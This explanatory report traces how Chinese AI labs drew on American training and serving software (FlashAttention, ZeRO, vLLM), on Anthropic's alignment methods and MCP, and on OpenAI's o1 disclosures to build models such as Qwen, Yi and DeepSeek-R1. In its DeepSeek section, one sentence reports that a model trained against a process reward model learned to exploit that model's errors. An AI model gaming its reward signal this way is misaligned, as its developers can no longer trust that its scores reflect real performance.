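| Tool | Maker | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Meta | Building and training networks |
| xFormers | Meta | Fast versions of attention and other components |
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | Splitting a model across chips |
| DeepSpeed | Microsoft | Reducing the memory each chip needs in training |
| Triton | OpenAI, from work at Harvard | Writing programs for chips |
| FlashAttention | Stanford and the University at Buffalo | Computing attention |
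| vLLM | Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego | Serving models to users |
| SGLang | Stanford, Berkeley and others | Serving models to users |
| Evaluation Harness | EleutherAI | Testing models |

Triton is the only one of these tools from a safety-motivated lab, OpenAI, though it began at Harvard. Philippe Tillet created it there, published it in 2019 and then joined OpenAI, which released a new version in 2021. Triton is a programming language for kernels, the small programs that do a chip's arithmetic, and it spares programmers much of the detail of CUDA. *Φ-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can improve this kind of software, lists Triton, FlashAttention, Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed, vLLM and SGLang among the field's main tools.

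EleutherAI's harness is useful because small differences in testing can change a model's score. When 01.AI tested other developers' open models for *Yi*, some results differed from the published ones, mostly because the prompts and the methods of processing answers were different. The harness standardizes these choices for many tests. Hugging Face used it for the ranking of open models that Yi-34B topped in 2023, so Yi's early reputation abroad depended partly on an American non-profit's code. Shanghai AI Laboratory has since built a Chinese counterpart, OpenCompass.

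### How FlashAttention avoids writing out the attention matrix

Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, and the slow part is often moving the results to and from memory. An NVIDIA A100 chip has 40 or 80 GB of main memory and 192 KB of fast memory in each of its 108 processors. The fast memory moves data about ten times as quickly as main memory. Standard attention code writes the full table of scores to main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to average the values.

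Alibaba pretrained its first Qwen models on stretches of 2,048 tokens. For each stretch, one attention head has a table of 4.2 million scores. At two bytes per score, the table takes up 8.4 MB, more than 40 times what a processor's fast memory can hold.

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, cut the keys and values into blocks that fit in fast memory and finished the whole calculation there, one block at a time. The difficulty is softmax, which divides each token's weight by a total over all tokens, including those the chip hasn't loaded yet. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running total $\ell$ and the largest score so far, $m$. When a new block arrives with scores $s_j$, it updates the total to

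$$\ell_{\text{new}}=e^{m-m_{\text{new}}}\,\ell+\sum_j e^{s_j-m_{\text{new}}}$$

and rescales the running sum of values by the same factor.

In the earlier example, "The lamp fell and it broke", the scores for "it" were 2 for "lamp", 1 for "fell" and 0 for "it" itself. Suppose the chip loads "fell" and "it" first. The largest score is 1, so their contributions are 1 and 0.37, the total is 1.37 and the sum of values is (0, 10). It then loads "lamp", which has a score of 2. The chip multiplies the total and the sum by 0.37, giving 0.50 and (0, 3.7), then adds 1 to the total and (10, 0) to the sum. Dividing (10, 3.7) by 1.50 gives about (6.7, 2.4), the same answer as before, and the chip never needed all three scores at once.

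Training uses the attention weights a second time, to work out how to adjust the model. FlashAttention recalculates them instead of storing them, which takes more arithmetic but less time. In a test on a GPT-2 model, operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, while traffic to main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The result is exact, so a lab can adopt the code without changing its model. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, puts FlashAttention's typical speed at two to three times that of PyTorch's standard attention. When a text doubles in length, the arithmetic still quadruples, but the memory needed only doubles.

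Bai and colleagues trained Qwen with FlashAttention, and 01.AI used it for Yi. 01.AI extended Yi to texts of 200,000 tokens while keeping full attention, in which any token can draw on any earlier one. Standard attention code stores a table of scores for every pair of tokens. At two bytes per score, the table for a single head would fill the 80 GB main memory of the larger A100. 01.AI also divided long texts among several chips, but that would not have made the project feasible with standard attention code.

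Baichuan used Meta's xFormers library instead. Its 13-billion-parameter model marks word positions with ALiBi, which adds an adjustment to every attention score, and FlashAttention was then poorly suited to such adjustments. xFormers had a memory-saving form of attention that allowed them, which was based on a method two Google researchers published in 2021.

### How ZeRO splits training across chips

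A model needs much more memory in training than in use. At two bytes per parameter, a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 GB. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, listed everything a chip has to store for each parameter during training:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which indicates how to adjust it
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 4 bytes for a running average of the gradient
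- 4 bytes for a running average of the gradient's square

The last three belong to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, so 13 billion parameters need 208 GB, more than an 80 GB chip can hold.

The simplest way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Each chip has a complete copy of the model and processes different text, and the chips then average their gradients. This is fast, but it stores the same 208 GB on every chip. Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft still gave each chip different text, but removed the duplicate data in three stages. The table shows the effect for the 13-billion-parameter model on eight chips, where $n$ is the number of chips.

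| What the chips divide among themselves | Bytes per parameter | Memory per chip | Numbers moved per chip at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 208 GB | 26 billion |
| Optimiser data | 4 + 12/*n* | 71.5 GB | 26 billion |
| Optimiser data and gradients | 2 + 14/*n* | 48.8 GB | 26 billion |
| Optimiser data, gradients and weights | 16/*n* | 26 GB | 39 billion |

The first two stages add no communication. Each chip updates only an eighth of the parameters, so it needs only the optimiser data and gradients for that eighth, and it then sends the new weights to the others. In the third stage, each chip also stores only an eighth of the weights. When the calculation reaches a layer, the chip that stores its weights sends them to the rest, which use them and then delete them. The chips send the weights once when the model makes its predictions and again when it works out the adjustments,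 so communication rises by half.

The first stage alone would fit on an 80 GB chip, but it would leave only 8.5 GB for the intermediate results of the calculation, which also take up a lot of memory. Using all three stages leaves 54 GB free.

Yang and colleagues write that one machine with eight NVIDIA A800 chips, a version of the A100 made for the Chinese market, had enough memory to train either Baichuan 2 model. Baichuan used tensor parallelism, the method used in Megatron-LM, inside each machine and ZeRO across machines, because tensor parallelism works well inside one machine but badly over the slower links between machines. It gives each chip a slice of every large matrix, and the chips have to combine their partial results several times in every layer. When Rajbhandari and colleagues spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two machines with Megatron-LM, the chips ran at less than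 5% of their maximum speed.

Baichuan also changed ZeRO, because the third stage's extra communication becomes a serious bottleneck on thousands of chips. It divided the optimiser data among all the chips but used the third stage only for the layers that needed it. The 13-billion-parameter model would take up less than 7 GB per chip with the other 4 bytes per parameter split eight ways inside each machine.

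Yang and colleagues report a speed of more than 180 trillion operations a second on 1,024 A800s. This must be the speed per chip, since a single A800 can exceed it, and it is about 58% of the chip's theoretical maximum. At that speed, training the 13-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens would take about 13 days, compared with more than seven weeks at a quarter of the speed.

01.AI used only ZeRO's first stage for Yi, along with tensor parallelism and pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different chips. Both Chinese companies wrote their own pretraining frameworks, which could add or drop machines as availability changed, so they took at least some of Microsoft's and NVIDIA's work as a recipe rather than as finished code. For fine-tuning, however, 01.AI ran the American software. Jobs such as RLHF and DPO need several models at once, and 01.AI's system could use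 Megatron for the model being trained and DeepSpeed for the reward model.

### How PagedAttention stores a conversation

Serving a model also takes a lot of memory, because the server has to store the keys and values of a conversation's earlier tokens, known as the KV cache. For each token, Meta's OPT-13B needs a key and a value of 5,120 numbers each in all 40 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 800 kilobytes per token, or 1.6 GB for a conversation of 2,048 tokens. Qwen 14B and Baichuan 2 13B have the same dimensions, so they need the same amount.

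Earlier serving programs kept each conversation's cache in one unbroken stretch of memory. They reserved enough for the longest answer allowed, because an answer's length isn't known in advance. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that these programs used only 20% to 38% of their cache memory to store actual tokens.

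PagedAttention uses a method from computer operating systems. It divides the memory into small, equal blocks and gives a conversation a new block only when one is needed. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, and a table records where each one is. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, a block holds four tokens and the user's prompt has seven. The first four tokens go into block 7 and the other three into block 1. The first token of the answer fills the last place in block 1. For the next token, the program takes free block 3 and adds it to the table. To calculate attention, it looks up blocks 7, 1 and 3 and reads them in that order. A conversation wastes at most the unfilled part of its last block.

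The savings let a server handle more people at once. On an A100 with 40 GB, OPT-13B's weights leave room for about 15,700 tokens of cache. If the server reserves 2,048 tokens for each conversation, it can handle seven. If it instead hands out blocks of 16 tokens, it can handle 30 conversations of 500 tokens each. Conversations that begin with the same instructions can also share blocks, and the server copies a shared block only when one of them needs to write to it. Kwon and colleagues built PagedAttention into vLLM, which served two to four times as many requests at the same delay as the best earlier systems.

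01.AI served Yi with PagedAttention. It also stored each number in the key-value cache in one byte instead of two, and Yi-34B uses Google's method of sharing keys and values among groups of attention heads. These two changes reduce Yi-34B's cache to about 120 kilobytes per token, less than a sixth of what the much smaller OPT-13B needs.

Programmers must rewrite their attention kernels to find scattered blocks, and the rewritten kernels can be slower. In *vAttention* (2024), Prabhu, Nayak and colleagues measured vLLM's own kernel at up to 2.8 times slower than FlashAttention-2. A version of FlashAttention-2 adapted to blocks was up to 37% slower than the original when reading a prompt. They proposed a way to allocate memory flexibly without rewriting the kernels, but vLLM is still widely used. *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) reports that in its largest group of software projects,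 those about training and optimising models, 301 use vLLM, 121 use SGLang, 21 use LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and 15 use NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. These are projects from around the world, so the counts don't measure what Chinese companies prefer.

SGLang specialises in programs that call a model many times. *SGLang* (2023) attributes much of the system's speed to RadixAttention, which keeps caches from earlier requests and reuses them when a new request begins with the same text. Ying Sheng and Lianmin Zheng, two of vLLM's original authors, also helped create SGLang, as did a researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

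In April 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that its training framework relied on PyTorch and that its serving engine was a heavily modified copy of an early version of vLLM.

### What Chinese developers have contributed

Chinese companies have added a good deal to the American serving tools. Alibaba released code based on vLLM for running Qwen on texts of up to a million tokens. Moonshot and Tsinghua University built Mooncake, which moves caches between machines and works with both vLLM and SGLang. Huawei engineers help maintain an extension that runs vLLM on Huawei's Ascend chips.

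Two Chinese frameworks, verl and slime, coordinate American software for reinforcement learning. ByteDance's main contribution is verl, which it developed with the University of Hong Kong. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and learns from their scores, and the two steps run fastest on different software. With verl, a lab can generate the answers in vLLM or SGLang and train in PyTorch or Megatron. *MOLT* (2026) cites verl's documentation for Megatron. Researchers at Berkeley used verl in January 2025 for TinyZero, a small reproduction of DeepSeek's reasoning training. Z.ai uses slime, a similar framework from Tsinghua that connects Megatron with SGLang. *GLM-5* (2026) describes using slime for all of the model's reinforcement learning.

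DeepSeek has replaced some of the American kernels with its own. In February 2025 it released FlashMLA, which computes its compressed form of attention and draws on ideas from FlashAttention, and DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices. For its 2026 model, DeepSeek wanted each token's result to be bit-for-bit identical regardless of which other requests the chip was processing, because this makes faults easier to find. NVIDIA's standard library, cuBLAS, can't guarantee that, so DeepSeek used DeepGEMM throughout, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains.

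DeepSeek also released MegaMoE, a kernel for mixture-of-experts layers. Experts usually sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel to them and back. MegaMoE splits the experts into small groups and sends the tokens for the next group while the chips compute the current one. This overlap made ordinary serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong version without it. The released code is for NVIDIA chips, but DeepSeek tested the same scheme on Huawei's.

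PagedAttention in its usual form also no longer suits the 2026 model. It requires every layer to store the same things, but the model's layers compress the cache by different amounts, and part of the cache covers only the most recent tokens. DeepSeek designed its own layout, which still allocates most of the cache in blocks. By September 2026, DeepSeek served its models mostly with kernels it had published itself. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that most of the model's layers need only 11 kernels to generate a token.

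American companies have adapted to these models in turn. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) cites ready-made settings for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in NVIDIA's own Megatron software.

### Could Chinese labs do without the American tools?

China has its own alternatives to PyTorch. Baidu released PaddlePaddle in 2016, and Huawei released MindSpore as open source in 2020 and used it to train PanGu-α. Both can train large models. Baidu pretrained ERNIE 4.5 with PaddlePaddle in 2025 and reported that pretraining the largest language model used 47% of the chips' theoretical maximum computing speed. Z.ai trained an image generator, GLM-Image, with MindSpore on Huawei chips.

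Few outside Huawei have chosen MindSpore, however. In 2025, MERICS searched Gitee, the Chinese code-sharing site where Huawei develops MindSpore, and found 684 results for it, compared with more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow. PaddlePaddle has done better than MindSpore, especially in industry. Even Huawei, which has a strong commercial interest in replacing PyTorch, joined the foundation that runs it in 2023 and writes extensions so that PyTorch works on Huawei chips.

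DeepSeek's replacements also contain American parts. DeepSeek wrote most of its new kernels in TileLang, a language developed mainly at Peking University. TileLang's compiler uses Z3, a logic solver from Microsoft, and software from TVM, a project that began at the University of Washington. To save memory in training, DeepSeek's engineers mark intermediate results to be recalculated instead of stored, and their framework uses TorchFX, a PyTorch tool, to trace the steps that produce each one. DeepSeek also still uses ZeRO, which normally splits matrices up. Its optimiser, Muon, needs whole matrices, so DeepSeek changed ZeRO to give each chip complete ones, which usually takes less than 10% extra memory.

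This software gives Washington little leverage. MERICS considers it unlikely that the US could restrict PyTorch or TensorFlow, because their licences let anyone copy and modify them. The licences of vLLM, SGLang and the other open tools allow the same. If American developers stopped cooperating, Chinese labs would keep the current versions and lose only future improvements, and they have engineers who know the code well enough to maintain it.

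CUDA, which NVIDIA owns, is harder to replace. A lab with NVIDIA chips can't practically do without it, and a lab that switches to Huawei's chips has to use CANN, Huawei's equivalent. MERICS described CANN in 2025 as immature and prone to crashes. By then, DeepSeek had judged Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, inadequate for training.

Training on Huawei chips has improved since. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining a small model on 2.8 trillion tokens with 128 older Huawei chips in about 28 days, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training DeepSeek-V4 on the 910C itself. Switching still took work in the second project. One training step ran more than 200,000 kernels and took 40 seconds, and many of the small kernels spent far more time moving data than calculating. The team rewrote some of the Triton kernels in AscendC, Huawei's language, to keep more of the data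 on the chip.

DeepSeek, Baidu and Huawei could probably train a good model in 2026 without any further American software, though DeepSeek would lose time if it had to leave CUDA. A start-up with no kernel engineers would be much worse off and would most likely wait for one of the three to publish something it could use.

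## What can be traced to Anthropic?

Anthropic has given Chinese labs several methods for training a model's behaviour and a standard for connecting models to other software. It has released no weights and very little about how it pretrains its models. Technical reports from Alibaba, Baichuan and DeepSeek all mention Anthropic or its model Claude, but Claude has probably influenced Chinese labs more as a product to match.

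### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three categories. Capabilities research makes models better at any sort of task, for example through more efficient training. Anthropic generally doesn't publish it, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Alignment capabilities research looks for ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and alignment science tests whether those methods work. Anthropic publishes a good deal of both.

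Anthropic counted RLHF among the alignment capabilities, along with constitutional AI, its own method of training a model on written principles. It acknowledged that such methods often have economic value, and that people in the field disagreed about whether RLHF "really" was safety research. Anthropic thought it was, because later safety methods had built on it. Chinese labs could therefore read about the methods that turn a base model into a saleable chatbot, even though Anthropic did not publish its work on base models.

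*Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reported that Anthropic had so far refused to release any open weights. In July 2026, Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei denied ever having sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but warned that nobody can withdraw weights after releasing them.

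The 2023 statement was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026, and the company still withholds a lot of information. It let METR, an independent evaluator, study how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

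A month later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, which the company had previously kept private. OpenAI had already published its own, and its chief scientist had proposed that labs use this measure to set limits on their own progress. A rival can learn from the loss curve how fast Anthropic's models have improved, but not how to build one.

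### How preference model pretraining works

OpenAI trained its reward models on comparisons made by people, which are expensive. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a cheaper stage before this one. They trained a pretrained language model on millions of comparisons from public websites, then fine-tuned it on a few thousand careful human judgements. Anthropic calls the resulting reward model a preference model.

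The web comparisons came from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. On Stack Exchange, users vote on answers, so a popular answer can serve as the better one of a pair. From Wikipedia, the team used edits that reverted suspected vandalism.

Suppose answer A about boiling an egg has 90 votes and answer B has 3. The obvious approach is to train the model to score A above B. Askell and colleagues instead turned each pair into two:

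- A labelled "good" should score higher than A labelled "bad".
- B labelled "bad" should score higher than B labelled "good".

The model learns from these pairs with the same loss as OpenAI's reward model.

After fine-tuning on 500 human comparisons, models that had first trained on the relabelled pairs were about 5 points more accurate than those that had trained on the plain rankings. With 5,000 comparisons, the gap was 2 points. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained on rankings has more to unlearn when the next task ranks things differently than a model that has only learned to tell good from bad.

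Preference pretraining helped most when human data was scarce. With 500 comparisons, it clearly improved models larger than about a billion parameters but did nothing for smaller ones. With 5,000, large models benefited less. In another experiment, the team replaced the worse answer in each Reddit pair with text from a language model, which worked better than the original pairs on two of the tests. A lab with good Chinese text could therefore make its own comparisons without a Chinese equivalent of Stack Exchange.

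### What Alibaba did with it

Anthropic's next paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), applied the method to a chatbot. Workers compared pairs of answers, choosing the more helpful one in some conversations and the more harmless one in others. For the harmlessness data, they wrote prompts meant to provoke bad answers. Anthropic updated its models with new comparisons about once a week, then publicly released about 170,000 comparisons.

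Alibaba used both the method and the data for its first Qwen chatbots. Bai and colleagues at Alibaba credited Anthropic with preference model pretraining. They tested their reward model after that stage and again after fine-tuning it on human judgements of Qwen's answers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model's choice matched the human label.

| Source of the comparisons | After preference pretraining | After fine-tuning |
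|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, "base" | 62.7% | 74.8% |
| Alibaba, "online" | 61.6% | 69.7% |
| Anthropic, "base" | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Anthropic, "online" | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| OpenAI, summaries | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| Stanford, Reddit answers | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| OpenAI, steps in mathematics | 70.6% | 70.5% |

Before fine-tuning, Alibaba's model predicted the choices of Anthropic's workers much better than those of Alibaba's own workers. Alibaba did not name the comparisons it used for preference pretraining, which may have resembled Anthropic's or included part of Anthropic's data set. Anthropic's "base" comparisons may also have been easier to predict, since the model did much worse on the "online" ones.

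Fine-tuning raised accuracy on Alibaba's own comparisons by 12 and 8 points, lowered it slightly on Anthropic's and hardly changed it on the rest. Alibaba used this fine-tuned model to train its chatbot, so the chatbot learned mainly from the preferences of Alibaba's annotators. Alibaba used Anthropic's data for testing and may also have used it for training.

Alibaba also borrowed Anthropic's names for the data. Its "base" comparisons contain answers from Qwen before RLHF, and its "online" comparisons include answers from Qwen after RLHF.

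Alibaba didn't report results for a reward model trained without the extra stage, so it is unknown how much the stage improved Qwen. The gain was probably modest if Alibaba had many thousands of comparisons of its own. Anthropic found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness improved performance on almost all its language tests, which would count as a gain in capability. But Alibaba had to mix in pretraining text during RLHF to protect Qwen's mathematics and code, so Anthropic's finding didn't fully carry over.

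In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team and researchers at Fudan University used Anthropic's method on a much larger scale, with data they collected themselves. They trained WorldPM, a series of preference models with up to 72 billion parameters, on about 15 million comparisons from public forums. They reported gains of 4% to 8% in Alibaba's internal tests when they added WorldPM to the company's RLHF system.

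### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's other well-known method reduces the need for people to judge harmful answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022) starts with a model that Anthropic trained by RLHF only to be helpful. Such a model will often comply with harmful requests, like one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi.

After the model answers, the developers show it one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, and ask it to criticise its answer and write a better one. They repeat this several times with different principles. The final version might explain that using someone else's wifi without permission is an invasion of privacy. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers.

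Next comes reinforcement learning, with an AI model in place of the human raters for harmlessness. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and the AI rater reads a principle and estimates the probability $p$ that answer A fits it better than answer B. A preference model learns from these estimates with the loss

$$\text{loss}=-p\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the preference model's scores for the two answers, and σ turns the gap between them into a probability, as in OpenAI's reward model. If $p$ is 0.8, the loss is lowest when A scores 1.39 higher than B, because σ(1.39) is 0.8. If the rater simply chose A, $p$ would be 1 and training would keep pushing the scores apart. People still supply the comparisons for helpfulness, and the rest of the process is ordinary RLHF.

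A developer can change the model's behaviour by editing the principles and rerunning the process, without paying people to label new harmful answers. Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a company could add that requirement to its principles.

Baichuan borrowed principles from Anthropic but not its method of applying them. Yang and colleagues had human annotators label prompts as helpful or harmless according to "key principles similar to Claude", whose principles Anthropic had published a few months earlier. They also cited a warning from Anthropic's research that making a model more harmless can make it less helpful. They found that safety training made Baichuan 2 much more harmless and left it about equally helpful.

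DeepSeek used Anthropic's constitutional AI method to train DeepSeek-V3, according to its December 2024 technical report on the model. For questions without checkable answers, DeepSeek used the model's own votes on the quality of answers as training feedback. It reported a significant improvement on subjective tests but gave no separate figures for this step.

Moonshot used a similar method for Kimi K2 in 2025. The model compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria, some of which described the values Moonshot wanted its assistant to have. By then many labs were using language models as judges, so it's hard to say how much of Moonshot's method came from Anthropic. Constitutional AI mostly shaped behaviour, but it also helped labs improve writing and other work that a program can't mark.

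### The Model Context Protocol

The Anthropic release that Chinese companies have adopted most widely is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. MCP is a standard way for an AI application to use outside tools and data, not a training method.

The owner of a tool, such as a map service, writes a small program called an MCP server. When an application connects, the server sends it a list of functions, each with a name, a description and its required inputs. The language model reads the list, chooses a function such as "find route" and fills in the start and destination. The application passes the request to the server, which returns the route for the model to use in its answer.

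Connecting 10 applications to 50 tools may take 500 separate connectors without a shared standard, but it takes only 60 with MCP because each application and each tool needs just one.

Baidu and Alibaba both released MCP servers for their map services in early 2025, and Alibaba strengthened MCP support in Qwen3. To make training data for Kimi K2, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub, added over 20,000 invented ones, and generated examples of how to use them. DeepSeek tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on MCP tasks.

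MCP therefore helped improve at least one Chinese model's ability to use tools, although Moonshot generated the examples and did the training. Chinese companies don't need Anthropic's permission to keep using the protocol, because its licence is open and Anthropic handed it over in December 2025 to a foundation run by the Linux Foundation.

### Is Claude the larger influence?

Critics of Anthropic often worry more about its products than its papers. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, one commenter argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up AI progress by racing each other. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early staff and investors the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described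 as advancing the frontier, but according to the post, the company never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk in the 2023 statement. It called studying frontier models a difficult trade-off, because the research might speed up dangerous technology, but research on much weaker models might miss the most serious problems. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun deploying it once public models had nearly caught up.

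In China, Claude's influence is easiest to see in programming. When Z.ai released GLM-4.5 in 2025, it tested the model on 52 tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. GLM-4.5 won 40% of its comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4 and lost 50%. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also accept requests in Anthropic's format, so programmers can use Claude Code with a Chinese model instead of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though he has a commercial interest in stopping it.

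The critics are probably right that Claude matters more than Anthropic's papers. Preference pretraining and constitutional AI improved parts of post-training, while Claude Code gave Chinese labs a product to copy and a market to compete for. But Chinese labs also targeted OpenAI's models, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit or blame for the race.

Anthropic's founders influenced Chinese AI before they started the company, through their work on scaling laws and GPT-3 at OpenAI. If credit went to researchers rather than their employers, Anthropic's staff would get much of it for GPT-3 and for the formula Baichuan used to predict its models' training loss.

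## How did Chinese labs match results whose recipes were secret?

Chinese labs worked from the few facts American companies disclosed, did their own research and, in many cases, trained on closed models' answers. DeepSeek-R1, the best-documented case, seems to owe most to disclosed facts and DeepSeek's own research. Closed models' answers probably mattered more for the coding models of 2025 and 2026, but most of the evidence about how much labs used those answers consists of accusations.

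### How long it took

OpenAI had already published most of ChatGPT's method when it described InstructGPT. With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped disclosing the model's size, architecture, training data and computing budget. The table pairs results from closed American models with early Chinese results that came close on some shared measure.

| American result | Comparable Chinese result | Measure | Time between |
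|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Yi-34B-Chat, November 2023 | Chatbot Arena rating: 1,117 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,110 for Yi | 12 months |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | First Chinese model to pass it, May 2024 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 months |
| Sora, shown 15 February 2024 | Kuaishou's Kling, 6 June 2024 | Longest video: 1 minute for Sora, 2 for Kling | 4 months |
| OpenAI's o1, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | AIME 2024: 74% for o1, 80% for R1 | 4 months |
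| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Kimi K2, 11 July 2025 | SWE-bench Verified: 62% for Claude, 66% for Kimi | 4½ months |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2 months |

AIME is a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source programs. Each of the two indexes combines many tests. Because the rows use different measures, the times are only roughly comparable.

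The Sora comparison is the weakest. OpenAI had shown chosen clips but not released the model, so nobody could run both models on the same requests, and a longer video isn't necessarily a better one. The ChatGPT row depends on what counts as a match. Baidu demonstrated its own chatbot in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, but no Chinese chatbot got close to GPT-3.5 in users' ratings until late that year.

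Epoch AI estimates the overall gap between Chinese and American models by taking the best Chinese model's score on each day and counting back to when the best American model last scored no higher. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so the gap between open and closed models is a fair substitute for more recent periods. Epoch AI found that this gap averaged four months in the first months of 2026.

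The newest estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between release dates can understate the gap in know-how.

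The gap also varies by task. In cybersecurity, the best open model was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In agentic coding, where a model plans, writes and tests software over many steps, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking in mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, as cited in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

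Matching a model's benchmark scores is easier than matching its usefulness as a product. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration. By contrast, they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic made its money from.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

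OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Before it answers, o1 writes out a long line of reasoning, called a chain of thought. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model to do this with large-scale reinforcement learning. It also published two charts, which showed that accuracy on AIME rose as OpenAI used more computing power for this training and as the model spent longer on each problem.

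The announcement described some of what the model had learned, such as noticing its own mistakes and trying another approach when the first one failed. It also included a few complete chains of thought, including one for decoding a cipher.

OpenAI did not disclose the training algorithm, the source of the rewards, the training problems or the model's size. It showed users a summary of each chain of thought instead of the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

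OpenAI's charts were probably its most useful disclosure for a rival. InstructGPT's fine-tuning had needed very little computing, and few labs had reason to think that using far more of it for reinforcement learning would produce better models. The charts showed that it did, across a wide range of computing levels, which made the idea much less risky to test.

Other public hints were misleading. In 2023 OpenAI published a study in which people marked about 800,000 steps in solutions to math problems as right or wrong. OpenAI used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on such a model, or on a search through possible next steps like the one in DeepMind's AlphaGo.

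### What DeepSeek had to find out

DeepSeek tried process reward models and search, then dropped both. It explained in its R1 paper that a single step in general reasoning is hard to define, and that judging whether a step is correct is harder still. A model trained against a process reward model also learned to exploit its errors. Search worked badly because a text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and DeepSeek struggled to train a model that could tell which partial solutions were promising.

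A simpler method worked for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1. DeepSeek started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and trained it with GRPO, an algorithm it had published seven months before o1 was released. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers in mathematics and for code that passed tests. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning in a marked-off section before the answer. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples to imitate and did not score the reasoning itself.

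Rewarding only the final answer can teach a model to check its work. Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times and happens to check its result in four of the attempts. Three of those four are correct, compared with three of the other 12. The average reward is 0.75 for attempts with a check, 0.25 for those without, and 0.375 overall, so training makes checking more likely. If longer reasoning also raises the average reward, the model's answers grow longer.

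R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%. With a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem, it scored 86.7%.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages, so DeepSeek added several stages to make R1. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only good ones. It then fine-tuned the base model on these and about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and harmlessness.

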